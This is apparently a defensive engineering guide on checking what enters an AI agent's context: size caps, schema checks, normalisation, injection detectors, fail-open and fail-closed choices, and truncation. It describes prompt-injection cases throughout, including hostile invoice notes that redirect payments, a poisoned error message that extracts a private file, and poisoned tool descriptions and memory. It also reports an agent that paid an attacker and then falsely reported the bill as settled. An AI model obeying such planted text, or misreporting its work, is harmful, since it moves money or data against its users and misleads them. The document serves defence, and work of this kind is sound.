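# Checking what enters an AI agent's context: size limits, schema checks, injection screening and logs

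## How outside text reaches an agent and can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle payments. Most of this work requires an agent to read text that other people wrote, such as web pages, emails, database records and error messages. The agent usually fetches this text to help it decide what to do, but sometimes an attacker has written the text to change what the agent does. Prompt injection is text that makes a model do something its user did not ask for. Microsoft (2025) reports that injection through outside content is among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

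One defence is to inspect outside text before the model reads it. An input-side check is any test or change that the surrounding software applies to text on its way to the agent. It may cap the text's length, compare the text with an expected format or scan it for signs of an attack. The software can also log everything it lets through. How much these checks can achieve depends on how the text reaches the model.

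### The agent loop

This section and those below use the example of a company that runs an accounts assistant. The assistant has four tools: `get_invoice` fetches an invoice record, `read_email` fetches a message, `pay_invoice` makes a payment and `send_email` sends a message. `pay_invoice` pays into the account the company has on file for the supplier unless the assistant supplies a different account number. An employee asks the assistant to pay invoice 2041 if it falls due this week.

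1. The application assembles the context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces its next step. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the employee's request.
2. The model produces either an answer for the employee or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. Here it requests `get_invoice` with the number 2041.
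3. The application runs the tool and receives a tool result.
4. The application appends the result to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model produces its next step from this longer context, perhaps a call to `pay_invoice`. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

The invoice record that comes back in step 3 has six fields.

| Field | Example | Who supplies the value |
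|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | 2041 | the company's own system |
| `supplier_id` | S-118 | the company's own system |
| `amount` | 1840.00 | the supplier |
| `currency` | EUR | the supplier |
| `due_date` | 2026-12-11 | the supplier |
| `note` | Thank you for your order. | the supplier |

The last one is a free-text field: it may hold arbitrary prose, and so it may hold instructions.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, describes the same cycle and stresses that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a request, and ordinary code carries it out. Checks can go between steps 3 and 4, where the application holds every result and can shorten or reject it. The exception is tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, whose results normally reach the model before the application receives anything.

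Text that enters an agent's context usually stays there. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one. A result fetched at the third step is therefore still present at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software has replaced it with a shorter version. A hostile sentence could survive even then, if the shorter version keeps its substance. Error messages enter the context in the same way as successful results. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to put the error text in place of the result, with a marker beside it, so an error that quotes outside text also brings that text into the context.

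### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to translate was an instruction to do something else. Willison compared this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form and a program pastes it into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and outside text, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

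Outside text can redirect an agent because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C pointed out that a database engine handles commands and stored values by different mechanisms, whereas a language model takes one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is.

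In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker plants text where a model is likely to retrieve it while handling someone else's innocent request. They demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, which leads the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough for this kind of attack.

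Chat formats wrap each message in markers that assign it a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to rank some roles above others. These markers have some effect, but the wording of a message can outweigh them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the marker from the internal activations of four models. Because the words were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. When the researchers then wrapped text written by real users in tool markers, the probes still rated it 76 to 88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes rated the planted command least like user text to 70% when they rated it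 most like user text.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports how 14 open-weight models handled contradictory instructions that were not attacks. When the user and a tool result gave conflicting instructions, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 68.63% of the replies that obeyed either one, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off did so in only 52.57%. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models followed the first between 72 and 95% of the time, depending on the model. At most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict, so a user would seldom learn that the model had followed a tool result instead. The instructions were one-line commands about matters like file locations and naming styles, and neither team took measurements of this kind on the largest commercial models. Those models may do better, but a role label that fails in about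 a third of such conflicts is a weak security boundary.

Microsoft points out that people put text into a model's input so that it can influence the output. An assistant could not pay an invoice if the invoice's text had no influence on its output. The `amount` field should determine how much money leaves the company, and the `note` field should not affect where it goes, but the model receives both fields as text.

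### What the attacker controls

Whether a check is adequate depends on the attacker. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) states the usual assumption that the attacker controls part of the data a tool returns, such as an email body, a product review or a table cell. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent or the software that screens the results. Stolen passwords and dishonest employees are separate problems that need other remedies.

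Any supplier, or anyone who can pass for one, can attack the accounts assistant by putting hostile text in an invoice note or an email. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems beyond the ability to submit an invoice. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacker had similarly limited access to an online shop. Posing as a third-party seller, the attacker could post a product review but could not read any customer's orders, and tried through the review to make the shopper's own agent email those orders out.

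The assumption is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, an attacker who cannot change a check can still study it and reword the text until it passes, which is why Liu treats detection rates measured on fixed, published attacks as upper bounds. Second, an attacker who cannot alter the user's request may not need to, because the request may leave the decision open. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. In an action-open task like this, outside content decides what the agent should do, so an email that asks for a payment does not contradict the user's request.

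### An obvious note and a quiet one

Suppose the `note` field of invoice 2041 contains an attack instead of a thank-you. An obvious attack would be a direct order to the AI system to drop its instructions and forward the company's recent emails to an outside address. A subtler note, addressed to nobody, might contain a polite, false statement that the supplier's bank details have changed, followed by a new account number.

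The obvious note is meant to change which tool the agent uses, so that it sends an email when the employee asked for a payment. The quiet note corrupts one input to the correct tool, so that the agent pays the right invoice, in the right amount, into the wrong account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the first action switching and the second parameter manipulation. In its example of parameter manipulation, an agent splitting a dinner bill picks the correct transfer tool and the correct colleague, but computes half of a total that a planted "correction" has falsified.

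Older attacks use obvious notes, and current models resist many of them. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user command to upload a secret file. The command worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except one, where it worked in 26%. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people by giving them a plausible reason to do the wrong thing. One such attack on ChatGPT used an ordinary-looking work email about a restructuring and worked in half of the trials.

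Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that looking for instructions misses the difficulty. For example, an email might request a travel refund and mention that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email only if the approval is real, but the wording can be identical either way. The same holds for an email giving new bank details, since suppliers do sometimes change banks. They also tested how firmly a model keeps to what its user authorised. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, each of which either claimed that the assistant had authority to reply or merely mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply anyway 54.0% of the time with the claim of authority and 49.8% without it, so the false claim added little to the model's existing tendency to act on what it read.

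*A2AS (2025)*, a proposed security framework for agents, describes a doctored invoice that makes a finance assistant substitute the attacker's bank account, and notes that staff cannot reliably verify invoice details at scale. In a test reported in *AutoDojo (2026)*, a benchmark that generates injections, an agent received a bill with a notice that the payment destination had changed. The bill contained no sentence that read as an order, and a screening tool let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result with an open-source banking assistant. Four automated attack services each tried three times to plant text in an invoice that would redirect a payment, and all twelve attempts failed, although the same services succeeded in 21 to 25% of their runs across the whole benchmark. Each attempt allowed only one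 planted text, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack of this kind does not show the agent to be secure. Text in an invoice can therefore redirect a payment, but an assistant's builder has to measure how often this would work on that assistant.

### Fixed rules and statistical judgements

Some checks give a definite answer. A program can determine whether a note exceeds 500 characters, whether `amount` is a number, and whether `currency` is one of three permitted codes. The same input always gets the same result, and the developer can state in advance what will never get through. Other checks, such as those that score text for signs of prompt injection, give only an estimate, so they will pass some attacks and block some harmless text.

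Microsoft similarly distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. It attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the system. But a small classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so randomness doesn't quite explain its errors, and rerunning the check usually won't correct them. Liu found, for example, that a detector called PIGuard gave 1.00, the highest possible score for an injection, to a tool's two-word confirmation that it had updated a password.

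A fixed rule reliably enforces what it tests, but nothing else. A 500-character limit guarantees a short note, but both hostile notes are short. They are also valid values for a field that accepts prose. No fixed rule can yet test whether text is an injection, and Microsoft calls that an open research challenge. This is partly why David C would rely more on deterministic limits to what the system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model. If `pay_invoice` refused any account not already on file, the quiet note would fail no matter what the model had read.

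Fixed rules on incoming text would be worth having even if nobody attacked. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call, including its own output. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could exhaust it. A faulty `get_invoice` that returned the entire ledger instead of one record might do so in a single call. Malformed results are harder to notice and can do more harm. If a supplier's software writes the amount as 1.840,00, with the comma as the decimal mark, an agent could misread a bill for 1,840 euros as one for less than two euros. Liu points out that a deployment which screens every tool result handles harmless ones far more often than injected ones. On most days, a size or format rule will catch a faulty export or a misplaced comma rather than an attack.

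## Where to place the checks and in what order

Hostile text can reach the model through any single route that is left unchecked. The employee's request to pay invoice 2041 is harmless and should pass a check, but the invoice record that arrives afterwards contains a hostile note. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, part of Amazon's security guidance for agents, lists checking only the user's messages as a common mistake.

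### Routes into the context

In the examples below, the accounts assistant also has a document search, a memory that lasts between sessions and a second agent to consult.

| Route | Example | Who can influence the text |
|---|---|---|
| User message | the request to pay invoice 2041 | the employee, and the author of anything the employee pastes in |
| Tool result | the record from `get_invoice` | the supplier |
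| Error message | a notice that `due_date` is invalid, quoting the value | whoever runs the tool, and the author of any text it quotes |
| Tool description | the text explaining what `pay_invoice` does | whoever runs the tool |
| Retrieved document | the company's payment policy | anyone who can edit the document store |
| Stored memory | a saved remark that supplier S-118 has changed banks | the author of whatever the assistant had read when it saved the remark |
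| Report from another agent | a summary of the supplier's contract | the author of whatever that agent had read |

*ClawGuard* (2026), a proposed security framework, adds skill files, which give an agent extra instructions and abilities.

Error messages are easy to overlook because they seem to come from the software itself. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) built a calculator tool with a clean description and a hostile error message, which required the contents of a private file before the sum could go ahead. The model treated this as a step towards fixing the error, read the file with another tool and tried again. The calculator then returned the right answer, so nothing looked wrong.

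Tool descriptions enter the context before the agent has called anything, so a check on tool results misses them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 45 attack scenarios, more than half of them planted in descriptions, on 18 models and 12 agent set-ups. The agent took an action the attacker wanted in 22.9% of runs, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions. A simple scanner that read each description when the tool was registered rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed attacks that arrived by other routes and some that were phrased as policy or written in another language.

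The rest of a tool's definition needs checking too. Kosman got Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to act on an instruction in an invented extra field. In another test, Cursor acted on a suggestive parameter name alone. A server can also replace a description after someone has approved it. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore advise storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description and schema and comparing it whenever the server sends its tool list again.

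Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it arrived. In tests reported in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents saved the attacker's text in 98% of attempts on average, and the saved text later took effect 60% of the time on average. Only two agents sometimes failed to save it, and both rewrote content before saving. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* calls for the same checks on everything written to memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's summaries of older memories. The application should also save each memory's source with it, because a model can't reliably tell where a passage came from once several sources share its context (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026).

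### What MCP asks of servers and clients

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent application calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the relevant page of the specification, says that servers must:

- validate the inputs they receive
- control access
- limit how often clients can call a tool
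- sanitise their outputs

Clients should:

- ask the user to confirm sensitive operations
- show the user a tool's inputs before calling it
- validate results before passing them to the model
- set timeouts
- log tool use

The specification says that clients "should" check results, which is a recommendation, so a client can pass raw results to the model and still comply. The "must" that applies to servers is a requirement, but it gives little protection because a malicious server will ignore it and an honest one may be unable to tell that a supplier's note is false. The client's check is therefore the one to rely on. Servers may also publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and types in a result, for clients to check against.

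The specification also recommends passing tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct mistakes, such as a badly formatted date, and try again. This gives attacks like Kosman's a standard route into the context, so error text needs the same size limits and screening as any other result. Errors from the checks themselves need them too, because many validation libraries quote the value they reject, and an application that forwards such a message puts the rejected text into the context. The developer can avoid this by writing a fixed message for the application to send instead.

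Developers have to add these checks themselves, because they can't assume that a framework does so. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit pointed to review by the host application. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted.

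### A workable order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sequence for handling tool results: parse and validate them, shorten large ones, and convert errors to a standard format. Results that may contain hostile text also need to be limited in size before parsing and screened for injection near the end.

1. Cap the bytes. The application stops reading when a result passes a fixed size, and logs what it has received before any later step can alter or discard it. A parser usually has to load a whole result, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes malicious servers that send excessively large responses to slow the client down.
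2. Parse the bytes into fields. If this fails, the application rejects the result, because a guess at what broken data meant could turn one amount into another.
3. Check the fields against the schema. This is quick, gives a definite answer and throws out fields that nobody expected. AWS's memory guidance also puts the schema check ahead of injection screening.
4. Decode and normalise the free text. The application turns escaped characters into ordinary ones, removes invisible ones and converts variant forms of a letter to a single form. AWS warns that keyword filters miss disguised instructions which a model can still interpret.
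5. Cap the tokens. Decoding changes the length of a text, so a count taken earlier could be wrong.
6. Screen the text with a detector, meaning a pattern list, classifier or model that scores text for signs of prompt injection. This is usually the slowest check, so it should run only on text that has passed the others.
7. Mark the text as outside content by putting fixed labels around it. Like role markers, these labels may help the model, but they can't stop it from obeying the text.
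8. Insert the result into the context.

In the invoice record, only `note` needs all eight steps, because a strict schema can limit the other five fields to numbers, dates and short codes, which can't contain a sentence.

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that validate text before normalising it (converting it to its standard form). The sequence above seems to do this, since the schema check comes first. This order is safe for a field with a short list of permitted values, such as `currency`, because the check rejects any disguised spelling of EUR, USD or GBP. But normalising turns some single characters into several, so `note` could pass the length check and then exceed its limit. The application should repeat that check after normalising.

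Decoding also has limits, since no program can handle every encoding. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner checked for two common encodings and caught no attacks that way, because the encoded attacks used a third. This gap may matter less than it seems, since instructions disguised with Unicode encoding never succeeded in 209 runs in their tests.

### Screening exactly what the model reads

A detector's score applies only to the text it was given. If other code changes that text afterwards, the model receives unchecked text. GCVE's copy of the *CWE-180* catalogue entry recommends decoding input before validating it and never decoding the same input twice. If the insertion code decodes a note again after screening, the detector may have scored gibberish that the model receives as plain instructions.

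Deleting text after a check can cause the same problem. *CWE-181* (2006) describes programs that validate input before filtering it. In its example, a script checks a directory name for a forbidden sequence and then strips out tildes, so a sequence with a tilde in the middle passes the check and is restored when the tilde is removed. Invisible characters in the middle of a suspicious phrase could defeat a pattern list in the same way if the application removed them only after screening.

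*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests summarising large outputs before inserting them, but a model summarising a hostile page may repeat the page's instructions in the summary. The application should therefore screen both the page and the summary.

Under MCP, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as plain text for compatibility with older clients. A malicious server could make the two versions differ, so validating the structured version doesn't protect a model that is given the text version. The application can avoid this by discarding the server's text and writing its own from the validated fields. It should then run the detector on the finished string and give the model that same string, with only the fixed labels added.

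### Attaching the checks in two frameworks

Strands, an agent framework from AWS, lets developers attach hooks, functions that run at set points in the agent loop. AWS Security Blog's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives sample code for hooks at three points. `BeforeInvocationEvent` fires before the model runs, `BeforeToolCallEvent` before a tool runs, and `AfterToolCallEvent` after the tool returns its result. Checks on tool results belong in `AfterToolCallEvent`, where the sample code replaces a flagged result with a fixed error message.

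The sample needs changes before it can protect the accounts assistant. Its first hook reads only the latest user message. Its check on tool results reads only text blocks, so an image containing instructions would pass unscreened. That check also submits the results under the guardrail's output policies, so a developer should confirm that those policies include injection detection.

The OpenAI Agents SDK has a similar mechanism, but the names can mislead. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an "input guardrail" runs only on the user's initial input and only for the first agent in a workflow. By default it runs alongside the model, so the agent may already have called a tool before the guardrail flags the input. The output tool guardrail checks tool results, and it can allow a result, replace it with a message or stop the run with an error.

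OpenAI's tool guardrails apply only to functions that the developer defines, not to tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A web page fetched by a hosted tool would therefore bypass them, much as it would with Anthropic's server-side search. OpenAI says that handoffs between agents also skip these guardrails and that an agent used as a tool has no setting for them, so reports from other agents go unchecked unless the developer adds code. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect and not relying on agent-level guardrails alone.

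Hooks on tool results don't cover tool descriptions, stored memories or documents that the application adds. To cover these too, a developer can write a single function that runs all the checks in order and let no other code add outside text to the context. A reviewer then has one place to look. Results from hosted tools still bypass this function, so a cautious developer might replace those tools with self-hosted ones.

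### When a check crashes or times out

A size limit or schema check runs inside the application and rarely fails. An injection detector is often a separate service, which can be slow or unreachable. According to the tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), teams tend to give detectors a fraction of the main model's capacity, so a traffic spike overloads the detector first. The application then either lets the text through unscreened (fails open) or holds it back (fails closed).

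Products differ in what they do by default when a check fails, and a setting's name may not make this obvious. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, a check that crashes reports that it found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this default "fail-safe", and developers have to switch on a stricter mode to get an error instead. On LiteLLM, a gateway that relays calls to models, the defaults vary by detector. The *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open, with a default timeout of 30 seconds, while the PromptGuard detector fails closed. The Strands sample has no code to handle a failed check.

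Suppose the detector goes down while the assistant is handling invoice 2041. If the application fails open, the model reads the supplier's note unscreened, and a successful attack could send 1,840 euros to a thief or forward company emails. If it fails closed, the invoice goes unprocessed, and the company may miss the 11 December due date and pay a late fee, or an employee may have to make the payment by hand. A late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one, so an assistant that can move money should fail closed.

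The choice between failing open and failing closed matters more if an attacker can cause the failure. An attacker who floods the detector with invoices could get a hostile note past a system that fails open. If the system fails closed, the same flood could stop the company from paying its suppliers, but it wouldn't give the attacker any money.

The application could give the model the five fields that passed the schema check and withhold only `note` until the detector recovers. `pay_invoice` doesn't need the note, so the payment could still go out on time. An email that is all free text can't be split this way. The application could instead let the assistant read the message but disable `pay_invoice` and `send_email` for the rest of the conversation, since the unscreened text will stay in the context.

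TrueFoundry, another gateway provider, has separate settings for what happens when a check flags a text and when the check itself fails. It recommends starting with a mode that only logs, then blocking flagged texts but letting texts through if the check fails, and finally blocking in both cases where strict compliance matters. This gradual approach suits a new detector whose error rate is still unknown. In the meantime, the accounts assistant could prepare payments for an employee to approve.

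## Limiting the size of tool results

A size limit is the first check in the sequence and the easiest to write. Developers need one because some tools return more text than a model's context window can hold, as *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) points out. Ordinary tools can also use up much of the window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of a software test suite whose output takes up 30,000 tokens in one call.

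### What an oversized result does

When the context fills up, the application has to remove something. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trims old tool results and then, close to the limit, replaces the conversation with a summary. It cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that side constraints survive this kind of summary only about 17% of the time. If a tool result is long enough to trigger a summary, the accounts assistant might be left with the instruction to pay invoice 2041 but not the condition about its due date.

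Some software removes text from the prompt without warning. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a test that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama kept about 2,000 tokens of the prompt and silently dropped the rest, including the tool definitions and the policy the agent had to follow. All three models scored 1% or less until the researchers corrected the setting. In a case from *CocoaBench* (2026), an agent comparing drug trials across 47 papers lost its early findings this way, fetched them again, and kept repeating the cycle until the run stopped at turn 71.

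An attacker could send an email long enough to push the developer's rules out of the context, and would then not have to persuade the model to break them. A long email also has room to repeat a false statement many times.

Large results also cost more because each later call to the model includes them again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so a 25,000-token result costs 25 cents to process once. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. At a tenth of the full price, which Kumar and Pandey (2026) assume in *TurnCost*, forty more calls add another dollar. Much of this spending is wasted. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool results, and never used 36% of the results. But across 600 coding runs, Kumar and Pandey found that the number of turns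 accounted for 84% of the variation in cost, and average result size for only 4%. A limit that forces the agent to make extra calls may therefore save no money.

### Accuracy in long contexts

In most tests from 2025 and early 2026, models became less accurate as their input grew. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models on questions about JSON, the structured text format that most tools return. As the JSON response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points.

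Agents did worse still in *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), which gave them 15 kinds of office task with varying amounts of material to read. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material and 14.7% with 256,000. Length alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because more material often meant more records to work through, and 256,000 tokens would not fit in the model's 200,000-token window.

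Newer models are much better at finding a fact in a long text. In OpenAI's long-context test, a model has to retrieve one of eight similar items hidden in a text. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. When *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a puzzle test with irrelevant puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be chance. Keeping track of changing information seems harder. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly stable between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but models got steadily worse at state tracking, such as working out what is still owed after a series of part-payments.

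The content of the extra text may matter more than its length. Yinuo Liu (*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, 2026) hid a sentence containing a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked small open models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found it at least 96% of the time at every length. When the filler consisted of similar sentences, some giving a different code for the same thing, its accuracy fell to 11–21%. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to limit results for small or older models, while cost and the risk of losing instructions are stronger reasons for the newest large models.

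### Six separate limits

A tool result can be too big in more than one way, so a single limit isn't enough. The values below are illustrative, and `list_invoices` is a new tool that returns all invoices from one supplier.

| Limit | What it prevents | Value for the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes on arrival | a response that exhausts the application's memory | 100 KB from `get_invoice` |
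| Bytes after expansion | a small compressed file that unpacks into a huge one | 5 MB per email attachment |
| Number of records | a query that returns the whole ledger | 20 from `list_invoices` |
| Tokens per result | one long text that crowds out the rest | 4,000 |
| Tokens per task | many results, each within its own limit | 50,000 |
| Time per call | a server that never finishes responding | 10 seconds |

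The application can count bytes while a response is still arriving, but it can count tokens only once it has the text. Compressed files need a separate limit because one megabyte of gzip data can expand to about a gigabyte. Ordinary attachments need this limit too, since modern word-processor files and spreadsheets are compressed archives. The application should count bytes as it unpacks the file and stop at the limit, because the file's stated size may be false.

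AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends setting time and memory limits from each tool's measured behaviour. The same approach works for tokens. A team can log the size of real results for a few weeks, then set the limit somewhat above the largest legitimate one. The log must record each result's original size. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that a test of a 30,000-byte limit was inconclusive because the researchers had kept only 2,000-character previews and couldn't tell whether any result had reached the limit.

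A limit can also be too tight. In *EarthVerse* (2026), an agent whose software heavily compressed its context listed files more than four times as often as one that kept more, because it was recovering information it had lost. It is often better to make the tool return less. Kumar and Pandey studied coding agents whose tools were designed to give concise answers, and the median result was 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and software. Similarly, a tool that returns only unpaid invoices would keep results short for the accounts assistant.

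### Claude Code's limits

Claude Code limits the size of results from MCP tools. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, it shows a warning when a result exceeds 10,000 tokens and allows at most 25,000 by default. Users can change the maximum with the `MAX_MCP_OUTPUT_TOKENS` setting.

Eight results of 25,000 tokens would fill a 200,000-token context, leaving no room for the standing instructions, tool descriptions and conversation, so in practice the eighth wouldn't fit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of one million tokens, which would hold forty such results, but an agent can make hundreds of calls. The total can exceed the window even if every result meets the per-result limit, so an agent also needs a limit on the total for each task.

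The warning alone doesn't stop large results from filling the context. In a Shopify developer forum thread, *using shopify dev-mcp with claude code, I keep getting warnings like*, a user reported results of about 20,200 tokens, which triggered the warning but stayed under the maximum. The user also reported that Claude Code kept having to summarise the conversation.

In the week of 30 March 2026, Anthropic added a way for tool authors to raise the size limit on their tools' results. The author sets `anthropic/maxResultSizeChars` in the tool's definition to at most 500,000 characters. Anthropic's reason was that some tools occasionally need to return something large, such as a database schema or a full list of files. The author's value overrides the user's setting for text, but images remain subject to the user's limit.

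At roughly four characters per token, 500,000 characters is 125,000 tokens, so two results of that size would overflow a 200,000-token window. A user who lowers `MAX_MCP_OUTPUT_TOKENS` to 5,000 can still receive 125,000 tokens from a tool whose author has asked for the maximum. The default limit therefore protects against honest authors who never thought about size, but only the 500,000-character ceiling restricts a malicious server. A supplier who writes a hostile invoice note usually can't change the tool's definition, but can fit more text into the result if the tool's author has raised the limit.

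Developers who build their own agent can avoid this by keeping the limits in their own code. If they accept requests from tool authors, they should review each request when they register the tool and whenever the tool changes. The fingerprints that Shaikh and Montaruli recommend cover a tool's description and schema, but the requested limit sits in a separate part of the definition, so the fingerprint should cover the entire definition. OpenAI's Codex originally applied one limit, set in the user's configuration file, to every tool. Version 0.152.0 added separate limits for individual MCP tools (*Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable*, 2026).

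Tool vendors can also ask users to raise the limit. Xpoz does this even though its tool can already return results in pages. Its *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes an error in which Claude Code rejected a result of 25,013 tokens, 13 over the limit. Xpoz's *Claude Code doesn't return results* suggests a limit of 100,000 tokens, which would let two results fill a 200,000-token context window.

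### What to do with an oversized result

An application that finds a result too long has five main options.

| Response | What the model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it with an instructive error | advice on how to ask for less | the whole result, and one turn |
| Keep the beginning or the end | part of the text | everything beyond the cut |
| Return pages | one page and a way to request the next | any page the agent doesn't request |
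| Save it to a file and show a preview | an excerpt, the full size and the file's location | anything the agent doesn't look up |
| Summarise it | a shorter version | exact wording, and possibly figures |

Cutting text at a fixed length is the simplest option, but it can do a lot of damage. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults. Its software had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. The cut always removed the end, so one field near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in only 4.7%. When they reintroduced the cut in a controlled test, the agent still found the fault because it could reach the answer by another route, but it made 28% more tool calls, or 43% more with the fields in reverse order. In a harder case with no other route, it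 failed in all five runs with the cut and succeeded in three of six without it.

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks and found two that cut text by position. LangChain's core library kept the first 500 characters, and smolagents removed the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Sehgal and colleagues avoided the damage this causes by dropping whole records, which requires parsed data. The byte limit applies before parsing, so it should reject an oversized result outright. The token limit can remove whole records after parsing.

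Cutting by position also gives an attacker some control over what gets removed. A supplier who writes a very long note on the first invoice in a list could push everyone else's invoices past the cut. A length limit on the `note` field in the schema check would prevent this.

Rejecting an oversized result avoids giving the agent a partial result, but it works only if the agent can ask for less. The error message that Xpoz quotes suggests pagination, filtering or limit parameters. Such advice seems to help. Kumar and Pandey studied what coding agents did after the agents' software had shortened a result. When the software included advice on how to narrow the request, 76.9% of the next actions narrowed it. When it included only a marker that the result had been shortened, 44.0% did, though there were only 50 cases of this kind.

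Splitting a long result into pages or saving it to a file keeps the full result available. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark for agents, cuts results at 100,000 characters and gives agents tools to search and page through the rest. The system in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) saves each command's full output and, when it is too long, shows the beginning and end, separated by a notice of the output's size and location. Current versions of Claude Code replace an oversized result with a reference to a saved file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that saving results over 8,000 characters to files, in addition to using short summaries, extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context overflowed. But an agent may never open the file, and if it does, it may use a built-in file reader that bypasses the checks on tool results. Text read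 from a page or file needs the same screening as a new result.

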